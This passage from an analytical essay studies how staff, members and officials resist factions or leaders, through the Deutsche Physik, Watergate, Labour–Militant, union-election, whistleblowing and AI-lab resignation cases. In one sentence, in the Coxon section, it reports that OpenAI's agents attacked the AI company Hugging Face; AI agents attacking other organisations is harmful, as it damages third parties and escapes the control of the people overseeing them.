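0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 20 = −11,

and he refuses every time. If he can tell, he joins the 30 percent who would win.

The ruler has to weigh that danger against the value of good work. Suppose an able vizier adds 6 points a year to what the ruler gets from office, and losing office would take away 100 points. If a plotter appears in 5 percent of years, the expected loss from having an able vizier is 0.05 × 0.3 × 100 = 1.5 points a year, so he is worth having. If a plotter appears every other year, the expected loss is 15 points a year, and the ruler is better off with a mediocre vizier. With these numbers, the ruler switches when the yearly chance of a plotter appearing passes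 20 percent.

The ruler can't easily solve the problem with rewards and threats, because the vizier has to trust him to deliver the reward, and he can only punish a plot that fails. So an insecure ruler gets worse decisions and has fewer people around him who could tell him which dangers are real.

Skilled staff have less leverage over leaders who value obedience more than quality. The calculation at the flood institute assumed that the council wanted the contractors' forecasts to be as good as the staff's. A council that mainly wants obedience can accept worse forecasts, and will find replacements sooner. It may even benefit if its ablest critics walk out, because it no longer has to dismiss them.

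But the model is about people close enough to the ruler to help overthrow him. Understanding flood models or atomic physics doesn't help someone judge which conspiracy will succeed. A ruler can usually appoint able people to technical posts safely, and sometimes he can't do without them.

### How German physicists defeated "Deutsche Physik"

Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, who had both won the Nobel Prize in physics, publicly supported Hitler from 1924. They led a small movement called *Deutsche Physik* ("German physics"), which rejected relativity and much of quantum theory as Jewish. After 1933 Stark became head of the national institute for physical measurement and then of the main research funding body. The movement wanted to decide who got university chairs.

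Alan Beyerchen's *Scientists Under Hitler* (1977) is the standard history of what followed. Other physicists argued that the movement's candidates could not do the work, but they did not strike. In 1936 Werner Heisenberg and two colleagues collected 75 professors' signatures for a memorandum to the education ministry defending theoretical physics. The next year the SS newspaper called Heisenberg a "white Jew", with Stark's support. Heisenberg appealed to the head of the SS, Heinrich Himmler, whose investigators took a year to clear him. The Munich chair for which he was the obvious candidate still went, in 1939, to Wilhelm Müller, an engineer who could not teach modern theoretical physics.

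That appointment was the movement's last big success. In November 1940 physicists from both sides met in Munich at a meeting sponsored by the Nazi lecturers' league. They agreed in a statement that physics needed theory, that the experimental findings behind special relativity were sound, and that quantum mechanics was the only known way to calculate what happens inside atoms. In 1942 Carl Ramsauer, an industrial physicist who chaired the German Physical Society, warned the ministry that American physics had pulled ahead and pointed to the military consequences.

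The physicists had leverage because they were hard to replace, as Müller's appointment had shown, and because the regime could drop Lenard's doctrine without losing anything it cared about. Historians still dispute how much the physicists' resistance contributed to the outcome. Mark Walker has argued that Lenard's movement never had firm backing from the party's leaders, and that the physicists won partly by showing the leaders how useful they could be.

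The physicists protected the content of their subject and some of their say over appointments, but not their Jewish colleagues. About a quarter of Germany's academic physicists lost their posts after 1933, and the German Physical Society told its remaining Jewish members to leave in 1938. Heisenberg could teach relativity, but he was careful about mentioning Einstein. Beyerchen concludes that the physicists were defending their professional autonomy rather than opposing the regime.

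This case gets two grades, as RubyGems did. The first is *prevented*, because the physicists stopped Deutsche Physik from taking over their profession, even though its leaders, Lenard and Stark, had been the earliest to support Hitler. The second, for the outcome against the Nazi regime itself, is *one domain protected*.

### One evening at the Justice Department

On 20 October 1973, in what the press called the Saturday Night Massacre, President Richard Nixon needed only a few hours to have Archibald Cox dismissed, although two officials refused to do it. Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate burglary and its cover-up, was demanding Nixon's secret tape recordings. Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss him. Richardson had promised the Senate that he would dismiss Cox only for extraordinary improprieties, and he resigned. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus,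 also refused and left. That made the solicitor general, Robert Bork, acting attorney general. Bork believed that the president was entitled to give the order, and he carried it out.

Richardson and Ruckelshaus gained almost no leverage from withholding their work, because the law specified who would act in each man's place and dismissing a prosecutor takes only one letter. Such a chain of replacements stops only if everyone in it refuses or the leader decides that continuing is not worth it.

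The public sent hundreds of thousands of telegrams to Washington in protest within ten days, and members of the House introduced resolutions to impeach the president. Three days after the dismissals, Nixon's lawyer told the court that Nixon would hand over the tapes Cox had wanted. On 1 November the administration named a new special prosecutor, Leon Jaworski, and promised not to dismiss him without broad agreement among leaders of Congress. Jaworski took his demand for further tapes to the Supreme Court and won, and Nixon resigned in August 1974.

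The leverage formula therefore needs another term, *P*, for the loss leaders may suffer from what outsiders do when they learn of the refusal. Leaders give in if *L* × *D* + *P* > *Y*. In this case, *P* made up nearly all of the leaders' loss. It depended on a free press, a Congress controlled by the president's opponents, and two resignations that made the public aware something was wrong. Petrograd's bank officials had no comparable outside support.

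Nixon never took away Congress's power to remove him, so he was at most trying to capture one office, the prosecutor's. Judged as an attempt to capture that office, the case is graded *reversed*. The two men who refused were his own appointees, so the case is better evidence about a leader's supporters than the Kapp Putsch is. But it is only one case, and nearly every institution outside the White House was working at the time.

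### Whether staff have any right to refuse

Nobody elected the Reichsbank's officials or Vikzhel to decide who governs. If staff can stop any policy by refusing to work on it, voters who choose new leaders still get the old policies, and the staff themselves become impossible to remove. Max Weber gave the traditional view in his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, saying that an official should object to an order he thinks wrong but, if his superior insists, carry it out as conscientiously as if he agreed.

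The usual reply is to distinguish refusing an unlawful order from sabotaging a lawful policy. When the council at the flood institute voted to close two projects, an engineer who disagreed could argue, and then either help to close them or leave. If she had lost the paperwork on purpose, she would have taken the decision away from the council. But if the chairman had told her to break the bylaws by striking his critics off the electoral roll, refusing would have left the decision with the people the rules gave it to. She could also have refused openly, so that a court or her colleagues could judge whether she was right, whereas sabotage works only while it is secret.

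Officials often have to draw this line before anyone has settled what the law is. Staff at Russia's education ministry resolved not to return until a "legal government" existed, according to Delo Naroda, while those at the food ministry recognised only the Provisional Government. But the Provisional Government had not been elected either. Lenin told his colleagues that most workers, peasants and soldiers supported the Bolsheviks. The party got about a quarter of the vote in that November's elections to the constituent assembly, and in January it closed the assembly after a single sitting. This strengthened the officials' case, but by then many of them had already gone back to work.

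The law was in dispute even in Washington. Richardson based his refusal on his promise to the Senate, and Bork thought the order was lawful. In November 1973 a federal judge ruled that the dismissal had been illegal because a regulation still in force protected Cox.

The distinction between lawful and unlawful orders helps least when a faction writes the law. The German civil service law of April 1933 was formally valid, so an official who refused only unlawful orders would have had to carry it out. Moral objections apply there regardless of legality. When a faction takes over without persecuting anyone, staff can instead ask whether an order changes who can remove the leaders. An engineer could refuse to help the council abolish elections, even if the bylaws allowed it, and still carry out every other instruction. She would be claiming a right that Weber's official does not have, and she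 might be wrong about what the council was doing. If she is wrong, refusing only that task, in public and at the risk of her job, at least limits the damage.

Vikzhel claimed much more. It refused to carry soldiers for either side, which kept railwaymen out of a civil war, and even people who wanted one side to win could respect that. But it also threatened to stop all the trains, which would have taken food from a city of some two million people to settle who sat in the cabinet.

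## Elections and party rules that let members stop a faction

Vikzhel threatened to stop the trains because it had no vote on who sat in the cabinet. Members of a party or a trade union usually have votes and a rulebook that says how to use them. The British Labour Party used both against Militant, the Trotskyist group inside it, but expelled the group's leaders in Liverpool only eleven years after its first full report on the group. The main clause the party relied on dated from 1946, and it changed far less over those eleven years than the people applying it did.

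### The report nobody acted on

Militant began in 1964 and took its name from its newspaper. Its members practised *entryism*, which means joining a larger party to win it over from inside while keeping a separate organisation. By the early 1970s they controlled Labour's youth section, which had a seat on the National Executive Committee (NEC), the body that governs the party between annual conferences.

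In November 1975 Reg Underhill, Labour's national agent, reported to the party's National Executive Committee (NEC) that Militant had its own members and full-time organisers. Labour's constitution barred groups with their own "Programme, Principles and Policy for distinctive and separate propaganda" from affiliating. The NEC voted 16 to 12 to take no action and not to publish Underhill's report, according to LabourList's *A history of Militant entryism in the Labour Party* (2016). A year later the NEC confirmed a Militant supporter as the party's youth officer by 15 votes to 12, against the wishes of the prime minister, James Callaghan.

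Left-wingers held a majority on the NEC. Most were not Trotskyists, but they remembered how the party's right had disciplined the left in the 1950s. In 1977 a subcommittee accepted that Militant held secret meetings but concluded that "Trotskyist views cannot be beaten by disciplinary action". It recommended recruiting more members and offering them political education. The quotation comes from Hayter's *The Fightback of the Traditional Right in the Labour Party* (2004), a history based on party archives and interviews mostly with Militant's opponents.

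In December 1980 another subcommittee found nothing in Militant that was incompatible with party membership, because Militant was not running candidates against Labour. The subcommittee also agreed that the party should expel a right-wing group that planned to run candidates against it. By then Underhill had retired and had posted his evidence to every constituency party and union at his own expense. When he wrote again to object, he got a four-line reply.

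### How the unions changed the committee

Labour lost the 1979 election, and in 1981 some of its leading right-wingers left to found the Social Democratic Party. A few union general secretaries, who became known as the St Ermins Group, decided that the NEC would act against Militant only if it had different members.

The trade unions had the votes to change Labour's National Executive Committee (NEC). If they agreed, they could decide 18 of its 29 seats. They filled 12 themselves and cast about 90 percent of the vote at the party conference, which elected the treasurer and the five members of the women's section. Constituency parties, where Militant was recruiting, chose only seven.

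The St Ermins Group's candidates made gains at the conference in autumn 1981. On 9 December an NEC subcommittee voted 10 to 9 to investigate Militant, and the full committee endorsed the decision by 19 to 10. Some of the ten subcommittee members who voted for the investigation owed their seats to the group, but the motion also needed the votes of two left-wingers, Neil Kinnock and the party leader, Michael Foot. Foot had told the NEC only weeks before that he was against expulsions. Hayter thinks he changed his mind after a group of MPs warned him that the parliamentary party would otherwise split.

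The investigators reported in June 1982 that Militant was breaking the party's constitution. They proposed a register of approved groups, for which Militant would not qualify. The conference accepted this by 5,173,000 votes to 1,565,000, but party lawyers, including Tony Blair, then advised that the register was unlawful. The NEC instead declared Militant ineligible for affiliation, and in February 1983 it voted 19 to 9 to expel the five members of the newspaper's editorial board. They appealed to that year's conference and lost by about three to one, although two thirds of the constituency delegates supported them.

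The journal article *'A different species'* argues that Militant lost this fight mainly through language. Its opponents called it a cancer, a parasite and an alien body until the party came to see it as an outsider. Militant always answered that it was the victim of a witch-hunt, which persuaded fewer people each time. This may help to explain Foot's conduct, since his own language changed during 1981. It doesn't explain the result very well, because most constituency delegates heard the same speeches and still voted against expulsion, and the unions' votes decided the outcome.

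### Five members who changed sides

Labour won control of Liverpool's city council in 1983. Massey says in *Labour inquiry into Militant* that Militant never had a majority among the Labour councillors. But its members were chair, vice-chair and secretary of the district party, which chose council candidates and shaped the council's policy. Derek Hatton, a Militant member, was the council's deputy leader and chaired the committee that controlled staff appointments.

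In June 1985 the council set an illegal budget, with more spending than income, to force the Conservative government to give it more money. By September it could no longer guarantee wages and had to send redundancy notices to about 31,000 employees, promising to take them back when it won. Local union officials refused to deliver the notices, so the council hired taxis to do it. Kinnock, by then party leader, attacked "the grotesque chaos of a Labour council" in his conference speech on 1 October.

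An attempt to get the NEC to hold a wider inquiry into Militant had failed the previous December. On 27 November 1985 the committee voted 21 to 5 to suspend the Liverpool district party and investigate it. The leaders of two large unions, including the left-winger Ron Todd of the transport workers, had written to demand action. The investigators reported widespread interference in the council's affairs, and verbal and physical abuse of people who disagreed with the local leadership, according to Papers Past's *Kinnock wins battle to try leftists*, a news agency report from the time. Two of the eight investigators, Margaret Beckett and Audrey Wise, wrote a minority report against expulsions, which the NEC rejected by 18 votes to 9.

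By Massey's count, Kinnock started the inquiry with a 15–14 majority on the NEC and finished it with a 20–9 majority. Five left-wingers had moved to his side: Tom Sawyer, David Blunkett, Eddie Haigh, Michael Meacher and Sam McCluskie.

At least two of them had opposed action against Militant. Sawyer had written for the bulletin of the campaign Labour Against the Witchhunt. Blunkett, who led Sheffield's council, at first sympathised with Liverpool, according to Progressive Britain's *Power of speech* (2015). In January 1986 he still belonged to a group that helped launch the newsletter *Witch Hunt News*.

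Massey attributes the five defections to what the inquiry uncovered about entryism, rule-breaking and intimidation. This explanation fits Sawyer and Haigh, who were both on the inquiry team. But Sawyer was also a senior official of a public employees' union, and the council had just threatened its own workers with redundancy, which gave him another good reason to change sides.

These men had defended Militant's right to be in the party, not its programme, so they had less to change their minds about than Papen did with Hitler. But they also reacted late, ten years after Underhill's report. They could still act because Militant had never gained the power to remove them from the NEC.

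### A walkout and a quorum

The change of sides mattered even more after the High Court ruled that the eight investigators could not also judge the accused, which left 21 members of the NEC to hear the cases. On 26 March 1986 seven left-wingers walked out of the first hearing. That left 14 members, one short of the quorum, and the hearing stopped (Massey 2020, *Labour NEC*).

The 14 who stayed included Blunkett, Meacher and McCluskie. Massey counts Sawyer and Haigh with the left. On that count, if members had divided along the old lines, the court's ruling would have removed four from each side and left Kinnock with a majority of 11 to 10, so one absence could have prevented an expulsion. With Blunkett, Meacher and McCluskie on his side, his majority was 14 to 7. A barrister had warned Kinnock about the ruling, and he told Hayter that he had kept some reliable supporters off the inquiry team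 for that reason.

The NEC then changed the quorum to half of the members eligible to take part, so 11 were enough. Massey gives the vote as 22 to 2 and Hayter as 18 to 4. The eight investigators could vote on this change but not on the cases. When the hearings resumed, the committee expelled Hatton by 12 votes to 6, according to Macau Daily Times' *1986 Labour expels Militant Hatton* (2024). Hayter counts eight expulsions in all, Massey nine, and Ferguson (2021), in *The New Vanguardists*, twelve. The party conference upheld the expulsions that autumn, and in 1987 a separate committee took over disciplinary cases.

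Changing a quorum in the middle of a trial looks bad, and a faction might well do the same, but this change did not make the majority any harder to remove. The conference still elected the NEC every year and could have replaced the people who changed the rule.

### Was it a witch-hunt?

Militant had real support, and it said the leadership was using the rulebook to suppress it. Its newspaper, Militant (1986), reported that the Labour Party in Garston, a Liverpool constituency, voted 46 to 2 not to accept the expulsion of Tony Mulhearn, the district party's chair. The party's organiser had objected that the meeting would be invalid if non-members were present. According to the chronology in *Appendix 1*, by Militant's successor organisation, the Socialist Party, Labour won one council seat in Liverpool and lost one in May 1986, so voters had not punished it for the crisis. Two MPs who supported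 Militant increased their majorities in 1987.

The evidence is mixed. In September 1985 Liverpool's council workers narrowly voted against an all-out strike in support of the council. Ferguson writes that most Labour councillors after the May 1986 election came from the centre-left. Militant also lost some ordinary party elections. In Glasgow Provan, its best hope of another parliamentary seat, its supporters lost the posts of secretary and chair, and its candidate missed the nomination by one vote, according to a 1985 article in New Statesman's *Reviewing politics* (2026).

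The charge against Militant was that it ran a separate organisation, and popularity is no defence to that. At his appeal in 1983, one of the expelled editors said that no such organisation existed. Kinnock considered this denial more disreputable than the group's ideas. Foot made a similar distinction when Militant compared itself to left-wingers the party had expelled in the past, saying that the earlier left-wingers had wanted everybody to know what they were doing.

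Militant had a better case on selective enforcement. The journalist Michael Crick, who wrote a critical history of the group, pointed out that several other groups in the party, on the right as well as the left, broke the clause as it was worded. In an issue of its paper held in the Marxists Internet Archive, Militant complained that the accused in Liverpool could not have lawyers and that no witnesses would appear in person. Both objections are fair whether or not the accused were guilty.

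Militant also predicted, in another issue held by the Marxists Internet Archive, that the right would next target Tony Benn, the best-known figure on the Labour left, and then the left in general. This was half right. Benn remained a Labour MP until 2001, but Kinnock used his new majority to rewrite the party's policies after 1987, and Benn's wing lost most of its influence.

Militant did not come close to controlling the NEC, so the national case is graded *prevented*. The Liverpool district party is graded *reversed*, although it is unclear whether local members could still have voted Militant out by themselves.

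### A union with two parties

Labour's clause, read literally, banned nearly any organised opposition, but the International Typographical Union, whose members set type in the United States and Canada, allowed it. *Union Democracy* (1956), by the sociologists Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, is a study of this union. It had two national parties that competed in direct elections every two years, while most American unions of the time had one ruling group that almost never lost. Members voted out a sitting president in 1938 and another in 1944.

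Lipset and his colleagues chose the union because it was an exception to Michels's law of oligarchy. A single union can't show which of its features matter, so they looked for differences within it. They traced its history, compared voting across its local branches and interviewed about 500 members in New York about their workplaces, friends, clubs and votes.

*Union Democracy* found that printers who spent more of their free time with other printers were more involved in union politics. Many worked at night, which made it hard to keep up with other friends. Printers had their own lodges, sports teams and social clubs, which union officials did not run. Unlike the German generals in 1938, they had a place to learn to speak and organise, hear news that the leadership had not approved, and find allies for the next election.

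The union's officers also had less reason to rig an election than highly paid officers would, because they earned only a little more than a skilled printer. An officer who earns a fifth more than the members loses a sixth of his income if he returns to his old job, whereas one who earns five times as much loses four fifths. Printing was respected work too, so a defeated president could return to it without much shame.

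The union's strong local branches were older than the national union and kept much of their independence, so opponents of the national leaders could hold local office. Union rules also protected printers' places in the queue for work, which made it hard to punish someone for joining an opposing party.

The evidence on friendships has a problem, because people who like union politics may seek out other printers for that reason. Lipset and his colleagues did not expect other unions to follow the typographers, because so many favourable conditions had come together in the typographers' case. They were almost as pessimistic about organisations in general as Michels had been.

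Social ties among members are probably not enough. Coal miners often lived in the same small towns and spent their free time together, but the United Mine Workers of America was for decades one of the least democratic unions in the country. Its president in 1969, Tony Boyle, appointed most of the district officers and used the union's money and journal to campaign for re-election. His challenger, Joseph Yablonski, asked the federal Labor Department to investigate before the vote, but it would not act until the election was over. Boyle won easily. Three weeks after the vote, gunmen murdered Yablonski, his wife and his daughter, and juries later convicted Boyle of ordering the killings. In 1972 a federal court threw out the election result and ordered a new vote under government supervision, which the reformer Arnold Miller won by about 70,000 votes to 56,000. The grade is *reversed*.

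Later researchers gave more weight to formal rules than Lipset and his colleagues had. In *Comparative Union Democracy* (1975), J. David Edelstein and Malcolm Warner compared British and American unions and argued that close elections were possible without two permanent parties if a union had several senior officials of similar rank who could compete for the top job. In *Left Out* (2003), Judith Stepan-Norris and Maurice Zeitlin found that among the industrial unions of the 1930s and 1940s, those with organised factions tended to be more democratic, as did those led by Communists. These findings support the typographers' way of dealing with factions and weaken the assumption, common among Militant's opponents, that a group with revolutionary ideas will abolish elections wherever it wins them.

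The two parties in the typographers' union could not stop computers from taking over typesetting, and what was left of the union merged into the Communications Workers of America in 1987.

### Four conditions, and where each one failed

These cases suggest four conditions under which votes and rules can stop a faction. None of them is sufficient.

| Condition | Where it helped | Where it was present and failed |
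|---|---|---|
| An electorate the faction does not select | Labour: the unions could decide 18 of the 29 NEC seats | Southern Baptists: churches chose their own messengers, but the moderates lost twelve presidential votes in a row |
| A protected opposition | Typographers: the losing party's members kept their work and could run again | Labour, 1975 to 1980: Underhill was free to publish his evidence, and the NEC ignored it |
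| Separate funds | Labour after 1981: union leaders organised with their own staff and money | Labour before 1981: the electricians' union helped to fund a campaign against the left, which still lost |
| An outside court or body that enforces the rules | Mineworkers, 1972: a court ordered a new election | Mineworkers, 1969: the Labor Department waited until after the vote |

An independent electorate is probably the most important of the four, because the others mainly help people reach the voters and get the votes counted. But the voters still have to want the faction out. The Baptist conservatives kept winning because enough messengers agreed with them or did not mind them.

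Money is also of limited use without votes. The Campaign for Labour Victory, which the electricians' union supported, had little backing from other unions, and several of its leaders were already thinking about leaving the party. The St Ermins Group succeeded with much the same kind of resources because its members also controlled votes.

Courts enforce an organisation's rules, even when doing so helps the faction, as it can. The High Court's 1986 ruling helped Militant for a few weeks. In Missouri, the courts returned most of the breakaway Baptist agencies to the faction they had tried to leave. Courts help insiders most when the insiders have already written rules for removing leaders.

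Staff who elect their own leaders find the first condition especially hard to meet, because the leaders do the hiring. Suppose 120 of the flood institute's 200 staff oppose the council and 80 support it, and a tenth of each group leaves every year. If the council replaces them only with its own supporters, 108 opponents are left after one year and about 97 after two, so its supporters are then the majority, although it hasn't dismissed anyone or changed a rule. Labour's unions did not have this problem, because Militant had no say in who joined them. A company can create a separate electorate on purpose, as the AI company Anthropic did with a special class of shares. The institute's engineers could ask for an outside body, such as a professional society, to elect some of the council, but they would have to ask while they still had enough votes to get the change made.

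## Resigning and telling outsiders

If the flood institute's engineers no longer have the votes to change its rules, they can still resign and tell people outside what they have seen. A resignation hurts the council by depriving it of the engineer's work until it finds a replacement. It is also a warning to others, because someone who knew the institute well chose to leave. But it leaves the council with one fewer opponent on the staff.

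### Who is left

Suppose that 40 of an organisation's 100 staff object to its leaders and 20 of them resign. The objectors are now 20 of 80 staff, so their share has fallen from 40 to 25 percent. To win a majority vote, they used to need 11 other colleagues, and now they need 21. If the leaders fill the vacancies with their own supporters, the objectors' share falls to 20 percent and they need 31.

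Resignations also make the remaining objectors less likely to act together. Suppose there are 40 objectors, and each will protest openly only if at least 20 others do. A conditional pledge could get all 40 to protest. If 20 resign, the pledge can't work for those who remain, because each has only 19 fellow objectors.

The resignations can make up for this by persuading other staff to object. If 12 of the other 60 staff, or one in five, became objectors, the objectors' share would return to 40 percent. But they would first have to hear about the resignations, and hardly anyone heard about General Beck's in 1938 because he agreed to keep it quiet.

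The calculation also assumes that the objectors who stay would act. The officials James Thomson described kept silent to save their influence for a later issue, and did so repeatedly. If all 40 objectors would have done the same, the opposition loses little when 20 of them resign, and a public explanation from those 20 helps it more than their silence would have.

How much outsiders learn from a resignation depends on what else could explain it. Suppose they think there is a 10 percent chance that the institute's council is seizing control. They also think a certain engineer would have a 30 percent chance of resigning if it were, and a 5 percent chance if it were not. When she resigns, they should raise their estimate to 40 percent. If she had a better job waiting, and so had a 20 percent chance of leaving even an honest council, they should raise it only to about 14 percent. A resignation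 is therefore more convincing when the person gives something up. It is less convincing when she has signed a promise not to criticise her employer, since outsiders can't tell what her silence means.

### Which public servants resist

In *Exit, Voice, and Sabotage* (2022), the political scientist Christian Schuster and his colleagues used surveys of public servants in Brazil to study resistance to bad leaders. Earlier research had linked public service motivation, a survey measure of how much people want to serve the public through their work, to good performance and commitment to the job. Schuster and his colleagues asked whether that still holds when political leaders pursue aims that harm the public.

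In a survey of Brazilian civil servants, the more motivated ones were more inclined to resist a policy by leaving, objecting or sabotaging it. If this is right, the people most willing to resign are also the ones an opposition most needs to keep. But these were only survey answers, and officials may overrate their own courage. Brazil's career civil servants are also hard to dismiss, so staying to resist is safer for them than for most company employees.

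### The prosecutors who would not drop a case

On 10 February 2025 Emil Bove, the acting US deputy attorney general, ordered federal prosecutors in Manhattan to drop a corruption case against New York's mayor, Eric Adams. Bove argued that the case was keeping Adams from helping with immigration enforcement. He wanted a dismissal "without prejudice", which would have let the government bring the charges again.

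Danielle Sassoon, whom the Trump administration had made acting head of the Manhattan office weeks earlier, refused. She wrote to the attorney general, Pam Bondi, that Adams's lawyers had in effect offered his help on immigration in exchange for the dismissal. The lawyers denied this. Sassoon resigned on 13 February. Bove moved the case to the Justice Department's Public Integrity Section in Washington, and its leaders resigned too. By 14 February at least seven prosecutors had resigned. Bove then told the section's remaining lawyers that he needed someone to sign the motion to dismiss, and a veteran prosecutor, Edward Sullivan, agreed, reportedly to protect his colleagues.

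As in the dismissal of Archibald Cox in 1973, the leaders needed only one person willing to sign, so the refusals held them up for only a few days. The resignations did more to alert outsiders. The prosecutors' letters became public, and the judge, Dale Ho, asked an outside lawyer to argue the question because the government and the defendant wanted the same outcome.

On 2 April Ho dismissed the case *with* prejudice, so the government could never bring the same charges again. He wrote that a court cannot force the government to prosecute, but should not let it keep the option of reviving charges against a mayor whose cooperation it wanted. "Everything here smacks of a bargain," he wrote. Adams escaped trial, the outcome the prosecutors had resigned to prevent, and the administration lost any leverage the charges would have given it over him.

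The grade is *failed*, because the department's leaders kept control of the office and of everyone who stayed. Sassoon and her colleagues had no way to continue the case from outside.

### Leaving to found a rival

Dissatisfied insiders can also leave together and build a competitor. The AI company Anthropic began this way in 2021. All seven of its founders had worked at OpenAI, often in senior posts, and they said they wanted to build a company that put safety first from the start, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*. El Observador's survey of such departures, *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas*, quotes one founder, Benjamin Mann, who later said they had felt that safety was not OpenAI's priority at the decisive moment.

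Their argument assumes that other people will build powerful AI anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, one of the founders and Anthropic's chief executive, writes that not building it would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. He describes a middle way, in which a careful company succeeds commercially and makes its competitors compete on safety too, in a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he adds the premise that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build the technology, which would make it matter who those people are.

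Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead a research infrastructure team and left in the late summer of 2026, no longer confident that the company's existence made the world better off. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, published that November, Zarkesh (2026) accepts that the founders were sincere and that Amodei cares about the world. But he objects to how people act on the founders' premise that their company is more likely than its rivals to do good. For people who believe this, keeping the company ahead becomes an altruistic aim, and they need a very strong reason to do anything that might let it fall behind.

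He thinks this explains how Anthropic's strategy changed. At first the company was unsure whether to do research that made AI more capable. Then it meant to stay near the frontier without speeding it up. Eventually it decided that it was desirable to push towards *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. It also dropped a commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions. Zarkesh believes that Anthropic has accelerated the race by advancing the frontier itself, giving Chinese developers models to learn from, and putting pressure on OpenAI and Google.

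Zarkesh also describes an incentive to think badly of competitors. Anthropic justifies its speed by saying that it does not trust the others to lead, so a kinder view of OpenAI would weaken the case for Anthropic's work. An employee who has built an identity around doing good also has a personal reason to avoid that conclusion. Zarkesh says he did not see how much this had affected his own reasoning until he left.

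The founders and Zarkesh mainly disagree about what would have happened without Anthropic. If OpenAI and Google would have moved just as fast, the world gained a company that publishes safety research and supports regulation. If they would have moved more slowly, the world may have lost several years of preparation in exchange for that research. Nobody can observe what would have happened, and Zarkesh offers reasons rather than measurements. He also credits Anthropic with letting outside evaluators into the company and delaying a training run to its own detriment. He may have learned what he had missed from three months of conversations with critics and employees of rival companies, but he may also have picked up new biases from them.

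The founders' departure left OpenAI with fewer senior people who cared about safety before its 2023 board crisis, as such exits usually do. Their new company, Anthropic, then gave OpenAI's remaining critics somewhere else to work. Jan Leike, who had helped to lead OpenAI's work on controlling future superhuman systems, resigned in May 2024 and joined Anthropic the same month. He is one of eight people on El Observador's list who left OpenAI that year with public criticism or warnings. Hiring can partly offset such losses, and OpenAI continued to recruit safety researchers.

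None of the AI cases here gets a grade, because the people who left or lost their jobs were arguing about safety and speed rather than trying to stop someone from taking control of appointments and rules.

### Jacob Coxon's seven posts

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives".

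He had been at Anthropic for only four months and would have had to stay two more for his shares to vest. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he therefore had nothing to gain from inflating the company's value, which answered a common suspicion that warnings about AI are advertising. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had criticised OpenAI as well, so it is hard to see his resignation as an attempt to help a competitor.

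Coxon did not disclose any secrets or accuse anyone of breaking a rule. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its rivals, but he expected that companies under pressure to race would cut corners. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon did not call the safety work fake. He thought it was inadequate for the pressure it was under, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

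He addressed his last post to researchers who were staying, and tried to use his own resignation to get them to speak up. According to *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, a Turkish news report in Yeniçağ that translates the whole thread, he asked whether they should keep their heads down because it was all happening anyway, or use the moment to demand different conditions.

Some of them did speak. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems act as their makers intend (alignment science), publicly replied the next day that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent and added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". In a group chat that the New York Times saw, one employee wrote that Coxon had said what they had all been saying, and another was glad that he had taken the chat public. Isaac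 and Conger also report in *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution* that some workers at AI companies were urging top executives to pause development until there were proper safeguards.

In Kuran's model, this was a case of objectors finding out how many they were, although those at Anthropic seem to have known already. The change was that outsiders now knew too. X had counted more than 115 million views of the first post by the time Axios published its interview.

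Amodei published his essay calling for slower progress on 12 September, four days after the resignation. *I Agree With Jacob*, a post on a personal blog (paddo, 2026), quotes him as saying that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But he did not list Coxon among his reasons in the essay. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, his two reasons were that AI systems were getting better at developing AI and that OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. He also wrote that his view had changed over several months.

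In November Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from that month to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already transferred dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was now moving more than 100 others. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Coxon's resignation may have made these decisions easier to make or brought them forward. The order of events doesn't show that it caused them, because the Hugging Face attack happened before the resignation and alarmed many of the same people.

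### From evidence to retaliation

*Whistleblowing* is an insider's disclosure of wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it. It requires more than resigning does. Suppose the flood institute's chairman has told staff to remove his critics from the electoral roll, and an engineer wants to report him.

She first needs evidence that a stranger can check. An email containing the instruction is stronger than her memory of a conversation. Then she has to choose whom to tell. The council is closest but may be involved, a journalist can publish the email, and a court can order the institute to restore the names. Whoever she tells must take up the case and have the power to act before the next election. Meanwhile, the chairman may work out that she talked and punish her.

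If there is a 70 percent chance that the evidence is convincing, a 50 percent chance that the recipient takes it up, and a 40 percent chance that the recipient can then stop the chairman in time, the disclosure has a 14 percent chance of working (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4). A recipient with an 80 percent chance of stopping the chairman in time would double this to 28 percent, whereas perfect evidence would raise it only to 20 percent. Anonymity may protect the insider from the chairman, but it makes her harder to question, and it won't protect her for long if only three people received the email.

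Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied how real disclosures went, using cases drawn at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers. One list is kept by the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group, and the other by Wikipedia. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. The researchers spent 90 minutes to three hours on each, recording 58 items such as the whistleblower's job, motives and treatment afterwards. Where the facts of some cases were unclear, they give a range whose lower figure counts only the confirmed cases.

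Half of the 30 first reported to someone inside their organisation and half to someone outside. At least 83 percent eventually reported to someone outside. At least two thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the problem, so most were quicker than Labour's left-wingers had been over Militant. Between 57 and 67 percent suffered retaliation, and 20 to 30 percent lost their jobs unjustly. Between 20 and 33 percent had taken part in the wrongdoing themselves, which makes them the closest match to a faction's early supporters.

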